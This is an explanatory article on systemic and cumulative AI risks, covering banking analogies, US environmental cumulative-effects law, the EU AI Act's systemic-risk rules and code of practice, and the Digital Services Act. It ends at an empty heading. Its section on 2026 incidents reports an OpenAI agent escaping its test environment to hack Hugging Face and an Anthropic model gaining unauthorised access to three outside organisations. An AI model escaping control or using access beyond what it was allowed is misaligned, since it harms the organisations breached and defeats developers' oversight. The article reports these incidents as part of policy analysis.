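# Systemic and cumulative risks of AI to society, and how independent researchers assess them

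## How a risk to society differs from a harm done by one AI system

Systemic and cumulative risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are risks to a society or to something it relies on, such as a labour market, an electoral system or a profession. They arise because many people and institutions depend on the same few AI models, because AI systems interact, or because small effects build up over years. Most AI tests cover one model at a time, usually outside the setting where it is used. Such a test, called a model evaluation, can reveal that a model gives dangerous advice or marks down women's job applications, but not a problem that exists only when a thousand organisations use the model at once.

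Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the ten tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so in practice this happens to nobody. If all ten employers use the same tool, and it always gives the same answer for the same person, then all ten wrongly reject the same 100 people.

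| Tools in use | Applicants with no wrongful rejection | Wrongly rejected by some employers | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 349 | 651 | effectively 0 |
| Two independent tools, five employers each | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| One tool for everybody | 900 | 0 | 100 |

Every row contains 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 applications, so an auditor who checked any of these tools would find the same 10% error rate. The shared tool is an improvement for most people, since 900 of them now meet no wrongful rejection, compared with 349 before. The harm comes entirely from how the mistakes are distributed, with the same number now falling on fewer people. No single employer can see this harm either, because each one rejects about 100 good candidates whatever the others do.

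These numbers are idealised. Ten tools trained on similar data would not make errors independently, and neither would ten human recruiters with the same prejudice, so a realistic starting point is somewhere below the top row.

### Three terms

A single-system harm is one that an investigator can trace to one AI system acting on identifiable people. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the investigator can identify the patient, the conversation and the company that runs the chatbot.

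Systemic risk is the risk that a whole social system breaks down or works badly because of scale, shared dependence or interaction. In a job market with ten employers, for example, a candidate rejected by one normally has nine more chances, but loses them if all ten use the same hiring tool. Researchers call the cause monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models so similar that they make the same mistakes.

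Cumulative risk comes from many effects that are each small or tolerable but add up or compound over time. For example, if a profession relied on AI for routine work and lost 2% of its unaided skill each year, the loss in any one year might go unnoticed, but after twenty years about a third of the skill would be gone.

A risk is systemic if it threatens a whole system, such as a market, and cumulative if the damage builds up gradually. A risk can be either or both. When trading programs react to each other's sales and crash a market in an afternoon, the harm is systemic, but it need not have built up slowly. A profession's gradual loss of skill through reliance on AI tools is cumulative and may never lead to a sudden failure. It also becomes systemic if the profession one day has to work without those tools and cannot.

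Slow accumulation can also lead to a sudden failure. Suppose the ten employers switch to the shared tool one after another, while the rest keep independent ones. After eight have switched, all ten employers wrongly reject about one of the 1,000 applicants. The ninth switch raises that to ten people, and the tenth to 100. Nearly all of the harm appears with the last two switches, even though all ten employers made the same reasonable decision.

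### Systemic risk in banking

Economists and bank regulators worked on systemic risk long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) defined it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts, with the symptom that most or all of the parts move together. The Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, called this probably the best definition so far but said that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it is unclear whether the run on one British bank, Northern Rock, in the 2007–2008 crisis counts. The same difficulty arises with AI, where it is no easier to say how badly an election has to go before the electoral system has broken down.

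Kaufman and Scott found that people in finance used "systemic risk" for three different things. The first is a shock so large that it hits nearly everybody at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss is greater than B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. A bank with enough capital to absorb its loss stops the chain. The third is a common shock, in which the banks need not owe each other anything. One bank fails, and investors pull their money out of others with similar loans before checking which are sound.

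The most dramatic picture of systemic risk is a chain reaction, or cascade, but there was surprisingly little evidence for it in banking. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all of them. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none would have if creditors had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble in American banking spread almost exclusively to banks with similar exposures to the same shock, and that it rarely if ever made a solvent bank fail.

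They wrote before the 2008 crisis, so their reassurance about solvent banks deserves some caution. The point about similar exposures is still useful for AI. In the hiring example, no tool passes an error to another, so a researcher looking for a chain reaction would find none.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, explained why nobody in the system prevents this by comparing it to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture and everyone suffers from the overgrazing. A bank or fund keeps the profit from its own risk-taking while other people bear much of the danger to the system, so without regulation it has too little reason to take fewer risks. The employers in the example are in much the same position. Each buys the best tool it can find and loses nothing when the candidates it rejects have nowhere else to go. Schwarcz also warned against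 applying the term "systemic risk" after the event to any large failure, a warning that writers on AI have not always heeded.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term "systemic risk" from a 1990 report on international payments, through the European banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to climate change, cybersecurity and then the EU's laws on online platforms and AI. They credit Schwarcz with a definition based on "cumulative losses" along a chain of institutions, but the definition is Kaufman's, and Schwarcz quotes it as one of several that contradict each other. "Cumulative" there means that losses add up from one bank to the next, perhaps within days, not that they build up slowly over years.

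The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. The Act's definition covers fewer sources of risk than the one used in finance, but a much wider range of damage.

### Cumulative effects in environmental law

Cumulative risk has a clear legal precedent in the environmental reviews that US agencies carry out before they approve a road, mine or pipeline. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires these reviews, and in 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued rules for them. Those rules, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever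 was responsible for them. The stated reason was that "individually minor but collectively significant actions" can cause serious damage. For example, an official deciding whether to license a fortieth drain in a wetland had to consider its effects together with those of the first thirty-nine.

The definition no longer binds federal agencies. The first Trump administration repealed it in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all of its NEPA rules, saying it probably lacked the authority to issue them, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The following month the Interior Department dropped its own requirement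 for cumulative analysis, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

The Act itself remains in force. Some states also have their own review laws, and California's transport department, Caltrans, has left its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* in place because it can still help with reviews under state law. Congress may change the federal system again. Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, reported a 73–25 procedural vote on 9 November 2026 for a bill that covers NEPA reviews, but the bill had not become law by mid-November.

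In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that an agency need not study the environmental effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one it is reviewing. The legal comment *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* argues that the decision erodes cumulative analysis. The Court complained that reviews had grown ever longer and had turned a modest procedural duty into a roadblock. That worry is fair, because a duty to account for everybody else's actions has no obvious limit. An AI company that had to estimate its own contribution to, say, a national decline in writing skills could make the same objection.

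### Harm to society, and risk from structure

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, drew on environmental law to describe how AI can harm a society. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) uses the example of a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person whom the system misidentifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to everyone in that position. Societal harm sets back the interest that all citizens, including those the system never scans, have in living in a society that treats people equally.

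Courts are good at handling harm to individuals but much worse at handling harm to society, because claimants usually have to prove that they were harmed personally. Smuha lists several reasons why people may not sue. They may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. The injury may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also have consented, in exchange for some convenience, to a use of data that affects other people. She proposes remedies from environmental law: compulsory impact assessments with public comment, an agency that monitors effects on society, and a right to challenge public decisions without proof of personal injury. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill.

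In 2023, Jun-E Tan objected that the line between collective and societal harm remains unclear, and proposed defining societal harm as damage to relationships between people. Recommendation systems could cause this harm by showing different groups such different material that they come to distrust each other. Researchers can at least survey people about this damage, but the definition fits the hiring example poorly, because the harm there need not damage anyone's relationships.

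The hiring example is also hard to fit into Smuha's scheme. The number of wrongful rejections is the same in every row of the table, which suggests a harm beyond the sum of individual harms. But ten rejections that leave one person without work are probably more than ten times as bad as one rejection, in which case that sum did go up. An assessor does not have to settle this, because counting errors per tool misses the problem on either reading.

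In 2019, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system does something unintended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) drew on international security to add a third category, structure, meaning the way a technology changes the situation in which people decide. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. An AI equivalent would be software that tracks missile submarines so well that a nuclear state, fearing for its deterrent, feels pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if AI controls none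 of the weapons.

They distinguish structural risks from the others by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. If the danger would stay about the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving. In the hiring example, if one employer went back to an independent tool, it would let through 90 of the 100 excluded people, but the other nine employers would still exclude them.

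A harm done by one AI system can also have structural causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The harm is easy to trace because it involved one car and one victim, but a better vision system would not have prevented it.

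### What the literature counts as systemic

The term "systemic risk" has many origins and now covers a great deal. The most methodical review of its use is *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024). They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers separately screened all of these by title and abstract, examined 112 more closely and kept 86. From those they drew 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

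The categories of systemic risk are control (AI acting against human interests), democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources of these risks are even more varied, and include monoculture, people's tendency to trust automated answers too readily, connections between networks that let a fault spread, races between developers, and terrorists' access to AI. Difficulty in noticing and measuring harm also counts as a source, because society cannot correct harm it doesn't notice.

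The review describes what academics have written and does not judge whether any of it is plausible. The categories are listed alphabetically, so their order does not indicate importance. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, that the search terms came from a brief and unsystematic reading, and that the sorting was a rapid first pass. The list is broad partly because of their method. They adopted the AI Act's definition and searched for "catastrophic", "existential" and "societal" risks as well as "systemic" ones, so the list was bound to include dangers that a bank regulator would not call systemic, such as a pathogen that terrorists design with the help of one model.

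Uuk and colleagues also observe that these risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident. If they are right, most of the risks that the literature calls systemic are also cumulative. Their observation is based on how 86 documents describe the risks, and nobody has counted the risks themselves.

### What makes these risks hard to assess

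Someone investigating a harm done by one AI system can often rerun the system and watch it fail again. A risk to society may have no single cause to test this way, because many contributors each played a small part. Smuha borrows the phrase "many hands" for this problem and finds it at three levels: several firms supply the components of one AI system, several people inside an organisation shape how it uses the system, and many organisations use similar systems whose effects combine.

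Researchers studying a risk to society also lack an unaffected group for comparison. A drug trial works because the people on the placebo do not take the drug. If researchers give chatbots to half of a group of students, the other half still read articles that AI helped to write and attend classes that teachers have redesigned because of AI. Comparing the two halves measures only the extra effect of using a chatbot, which could be zero even if AI has a large effect on both halves. To measure the full effect, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without AI, from past trends, places that adopted AI later, or a theoretical model. Critics can reasonably dispute any of these.

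Gradual harms are also harder to assess because they take time to detect. If a profession loses 2% of its skill a year, an annual test with a five-point margin of error would need about three years to detect the decline. By then, developers would have replaced the AI models that the professionals were using when the study began.

Even when the damage is plain and the records are good, experts may disagree about the cause. About two thousand American banks failed in each year from 1930 to 1933. Schwarcz cites an economist who, more than seventy years later, attributed between a third and a half of bank failures in the period to contagion and cash shortages. Schwarcz also cites two others who argued that most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. Both views could be roughly right, so there is still much room to argue about how much of the damage the system caused.

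In *Risk of What*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) argue that the field of system safety, which has traditionally dealt with physical injury and damage, should also cover psychological harm from AI. They advise against adding systemic harms, because these pose practical problems that current safety methods cannot solve. This seems a sound judgement about those methods, but economists and historians have long studied bad outcomes that nobody intended, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the work on AI for that reason.

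Four views of where the danger lies have shaped most work on assessing these risks. The first is that it comes mainly from the most capable general-purpose models, so the first task is to find out what those models can do. The second is that it comes from shared dependence and interaction, so a mediocre model used by every bank could matter more than a brilliant one used by a few. The third is that small harms weaken institutions over the years until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. The fourth is that societies will adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies, and that forecasts are too gloomy if they leave out this adaptation.

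## The view that systemic risk comes from the most capable models

On the first view, society should worry most about the few AI models that can do things no earlier software could, such as carry out a cyberattack from start to finish or guide an amateur through work that used to need a trained scientist. The European Union based its rules for general-purpose AI models on this idea.

### The case for starting with capability

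The main argument for this view is the severity of the possible harm. In the hiring example, a shared tool shut 100 good candidates out of work. A model that helped one group make and release a dangerous pathogen could contribute to millions of deaths, and if a model escaped its developer's control, nobody might be able to switch it off. Nobody could undo a pandemic either, whereas employers can replace an unfair hiring tool once somebody notices the problem.

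Capable models can also remove the protection that high costs gave against cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of technology, gave an example in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* in July 2026. A major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, but advanced AI can produce the code to exploit a flaw in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. If the price falls that far, many more people can afford to attack a hospital or a power grid.

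Thousands of companies build products on a few general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it. For the same reason, the developer can often fix the flaw for all of them by correcting the model once.

Regulators can also reach developers more easily than they can reach a whole society. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code of practice for developers, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the AI Act's systemic-risk obligations. A government may only need to stop one company from releasing a dangerous model to keep it off the market, but to stop a profession from slowly losing its skills, it would have to influence schools, employers and perhaps millions of users.

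Withholding a model achieves the most at the frontier, because it does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. The chapter applies the same reasoning to theft, so a company need not follow its security rules for a model less capable than one already free to download.

The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the view. If a rival will release an equally capable model in six months, one company's restraint delays the danger by only six months. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the danger would then be structural, caused by the race between developers. Regulators could respond by binding all the leading developers at once, which is feasible with 15 companies that all want to sell in Europe but much harder if some don't.

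### What the AI Act counts as systemic

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers.

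The definition works well for a pathogen and badly for the hiring example:

| Part of the definition | A model helps terrorists to design a pathogen | Ten employers share a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if weaker models could not give the same help | Probably not, since a much weaker model can sort applications |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yes | Yes, if enough employers do it |
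| Can spread along the value chain | Yes, through products built on the model | Yes, if the tool runs on a general-purpose model |

These answers depend mostly on the word "specific," and a court might read the text differently. The harm in the hiring example does not require an advanced model.

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, states the legislators' premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". A bank regulator would find this odd. Continental Illinois, for example, was dangerous because so many other banks had money in it, rather than because it was unusually good at banking.

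The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the annotated copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve. If the definition is read literally, a model can fall below the threshold without changing, even while more people come to depend on it.

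Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. A chip performing 10^15 of these a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take just under twelve days.

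This number is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

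The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024). These include the model's size, its training data, the computation used to train it, its types of input and output, its test results and its reach. As adopted in 2024, the annex presumes a high impact from reach once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can therefore cover a widely used model that is not the most advanced. However, the definition of the "systemic risks" that the developer would then have to assess still ties them to high-impact capabilities.

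The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried, by contrast, that the law would soon cover too many models. Only a handful exceeded the threshold when the EU adopted it, but the experts cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to create a fast way to contest the presumption, and to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

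EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed some parts of the Act but not the systemic-risk obligations, according to the National Law Review. In its summary of *Article 51*, which accompanies the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission still describes high-impact capabilities as the test for systemic risk.

### How a company assesses its own model

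The code of practice is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta notably did not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, for example a model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

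It begins by identifying risks. Appendix 1 of the safety chapter makes four of them compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each risk the company writes scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to break into a water company's controls.

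The company then analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. It also tests the model itself, partly with open-ended tests that look for unexpected abilities. It uses up-to-date risk modelling methods to work out how the harm could happen and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

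Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. In this case, the lower tier might be finding common flaws in small programs, and the higher one breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The company must leave a safety margin because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

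If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead. It can withhold the model, limit access to vetted customers or train the model to refuse certain requests. It must also protect the model from theft, at least by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Then it repeats the whole assessment.

After release, the company must keep watching for problems by gathering complaints and incident reports and by giving independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days of finding out. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to someone's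 health or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The rules for risks to society as a whole are looser. Appendix 1 lists these risks as one of five types that a company must consider, along with risks to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Its examples include risks to economic security, democratic processes and public mental health, as well as the concentration of power. But the company decides which of these risks are systemic for its own model, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. If capability tiers do not suit these wider risks, the company may also use another test to decide whether they are acceptable.

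This procedure suits a danger that one model could create alone much better than it suits cumulative risk, because each company judges only the risks from its own model. If fifteen companies' chatbots together weakened a profession's skills, each company could truthfully report that its own share was small. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives reports from all the signatories and could in principle add the effects together, but the chapter doesn't require anyone to do so. The US rules on cumulative effects, now withdrawn, were meant to prevent individually small effects from being overlooked in this way.

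### The dispute over fundamental rights

In March 2025, a draft of the code made it optional for companies to assess discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments. Rights groups also objected.

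The politicians argued that the draft had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. Capability, or in some cases reach, determines whether the rules cover a model. The developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights, which the definition names. Similarly, a law might apply only to vehicles above a certain weight but still require them to have working headlights, even though bad headlights are also dangerous on small cars.

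They also objected on constitutional grounds. The EU's highest court has ruled that only the legislature can settle the essential rules of a law, so a voluntary code could not narrow what Parliament and the governments had agreed. They feared the consequences if a leading developer adopted extreme political positions or made it easier for a foreign power to interfere in an election.

The rights groups' case rests on evidence of discrimination by AI systems, which researchers have documented many times and can measure in today's models. By contrast, nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. On this argument, a regulator with a small staff should deal first with harms that are already happening, especially since, for the reasons Smuha listed, the victims may never sue. The capability view's point about spread also supports this case. If a model marks down women's job applications,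 every hiring product built on it may do the same, and the developer is in the best position to correct it.

Records of past incidents also support putting documented harms first. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AI incident reports by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that harm so far correlates only weakly with capability. This is plausible, since a crude scoring program can ruin thousands of people if a benefits office trusts it, and careful users may do little damage with a very advanced model.

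The finding is a good reason not to use capability as the only measure of risk. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a disaster that has never happened does not appear in an incident database, however likely it is to happen next year. The most capable models have also been in use for the shortest time, so there has been less time for incidents involving them to occur.

The disagreement over priorities depends heavily on the unknown chance of an AI-assisted attack. Suppose a documented harm such as discrimination ruins 1,000 lives a year, and an attack would ruin a million. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the expected toll is 10,000 lives and the attack deserves more attention. If it is 0.01%, the expected toll is 100 and discrimination comes first. A regulator would also want to know how much of each harm it could prevent, which may favour tackling discrimination first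 even if the chance of an attack is 1%.

When the final code appeared in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs defended a narrow scope in a statement that didn't mention the protest. They wrote that the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that they had drafted the chapter on that basis. They also referred to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Appendix 1 cites the Act's instruction to take account of international approaches as one basis for its four compulsory risks.

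The chairs have a good point about the wording, since discrimination by a hiring tool does not require a frontier model and is hard to call "specific" to frontier capabilities. But the politicians are better placed to say what the legislature meant, and the chairs' reading gives the reference to fundamental rights little effect. The final code partly meets the objection by requiring companies to at least consider risks to fundamental rights and democracy, though a company can easily consider them and then set them aside.

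One could reply to the rights groups that other rules deal with discrimination, including the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring. But the Digital Omnibus has postponed some of those requirements. The new date for AI built into medical devices, machinery and toys is August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) describes both incidents in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Before they happened, a sceptic could reasonably have described loss of control as a hypothetical danger.

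These incidents strengthen the capability view. A weak model could not have broken into another company's systems by itself, so the harm depended directly on capability, whatever the correlation between the two in older records. However, investigators could trace each intrusion to one developer's system and to particular victims, which makes these single-system harms. The incidents show that the most capable models can get past their developers' controls, but not how often this will happen or whether it could bring down something as large as a payment system.

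The incidents came just as the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

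The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and put extra questions to developers of models that pose systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the AI Office found them insufficient.

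The Act may not apply to the two intrusions, because both began in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion covers a test in which a model breaks into somebody else's computers. If it does, a law designed around the most capable models has a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a new model can do. The code of practice does cover development before release, so its signatories may have promised more than the Act can compel.

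The intrusions have also revived the argument about priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources "solely" on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should not let headlines determine what it enforces. Axel Voss, one of the eight politicians who had protested in 2025, hoped that the AI Office would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. In its August announcement, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, but the questions it has described publicly so far are mostly about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

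The choice matters because the AI Office is small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Assigning officials to investigate escaped agents leaves fewer to check what companies wrote about discrimination or democracy.

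## The view that systemic risk comes from shared models and connected systems

The second view holds that a model endangers society when many people and institutions depend on it, or when it connects them so that one failure can spread to the rest, and that the model's capabilities matter less.

In the latest version of their paper, prepared for a June 2026 conference in Montreal, Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk contradicts decades of research on finance. Economists who study financial crises look at how institutions affect each other, whereas the Act ties the risk to what the most advanced models can do. Its threshold for training computation could miss a small AI system built deep into a power grid and include an enormous model that few people use.

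EU law already contained a broader definition of systemic risk. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, defines it as a possible disruption of that system with serious consequences for the wider economy. An earlier draft by Hacker and colleagues quotes another sentence from the definition, under which any type of financial institution, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

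Hacker and colleagues describe financial crises mainly as cascades, but their argument about AI also covers shared errors that never spread from one institution to another, as in the hiring example.

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for calling a risk systemic. Chatbots that make up facts show how the criteria work:

- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects a large part of a system, as when people across the EU read false answers every day.
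- **Collective harm.** The damage exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. People may stop trusting any source, including evidence in court.
- **Irreversibility.** The damage may be hard or impossible to undo. Correcting one false answer does not restore lost trust.
- **Complexity.** Connections spread the harm in ways that nobody can fully predict, for example through products built on the same chatbot.

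ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a serious harm to one person, but not a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional. They don't specify how many cases would make the risk systemic.

They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. At the single-model level, many organisations depend on one model, so a biased language model can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together because developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. For instance, trading models from rival suppliers might all recommend selling in the same crisis.

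At the model-platform level, a large platform spreads what a model produces. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which spread on X. Less advanced image models could already produce fake nudes, so the damage came mostly from X putting the tool and a huge audience in the same place, not from the model's capability.

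At the model-institution level, a public body or company builds a model into its decisions. If police use software trained on past arrests to decide where to patrol, they will patrol most where they made the most arrests in the past. They then make more arrests there, and these are added to the next round of training data.

Researchers can find bias in one model by testing that model alone, but to learn whether rival models fail on the same cases, they have to give those cases to several models.

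### The Digital Services Act

Hacker and colleagues prefer the treatment of systemic risk in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its systemic-risk rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including their algorithms. It lists four kinds:

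- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and protection from discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or physical and mental well-being

Companies must assess these risks every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check compliance, and the companies must publish the assessments and the audits.

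The AI Act limits systemic risk to the most advanced models and requires that the risk affect the EU market. The DSA has neither limit. An old platform, for example, stays covered as long as it keeps its users. Hacker and colleagues would remove both limits from the AI Act. They considered three ways to read the Act's requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and reluctantly concluded that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

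That reading leads to an odd result for false output. If better models make errors less often, false output is hard to call specific to advanced models, even though wider use can increase the total amount. In a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues, which Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate of false output fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the direction of the change still matters here. At those rates, the amount of false output would rise by 45% if the better model attracted twice as many questions.

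The DSA also has a gap, because it regulates services and not the models behind them. Its systemic-risk rules used to exclude popular chatbots that weren't part of a large platform or search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules, its first such designation of an AI chatbot, and gave the developer until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

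When a company builds a model into a service that the DSA covers, a recital of the AI Act presumes that the company has met its AI Act duties too, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. Microsoft, for example, would have to examine both how often a chatbot makes mistakes and how the reach of its search engine, Bing, changes the effect of those mistakes.

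### What the platforms' assessments have shown

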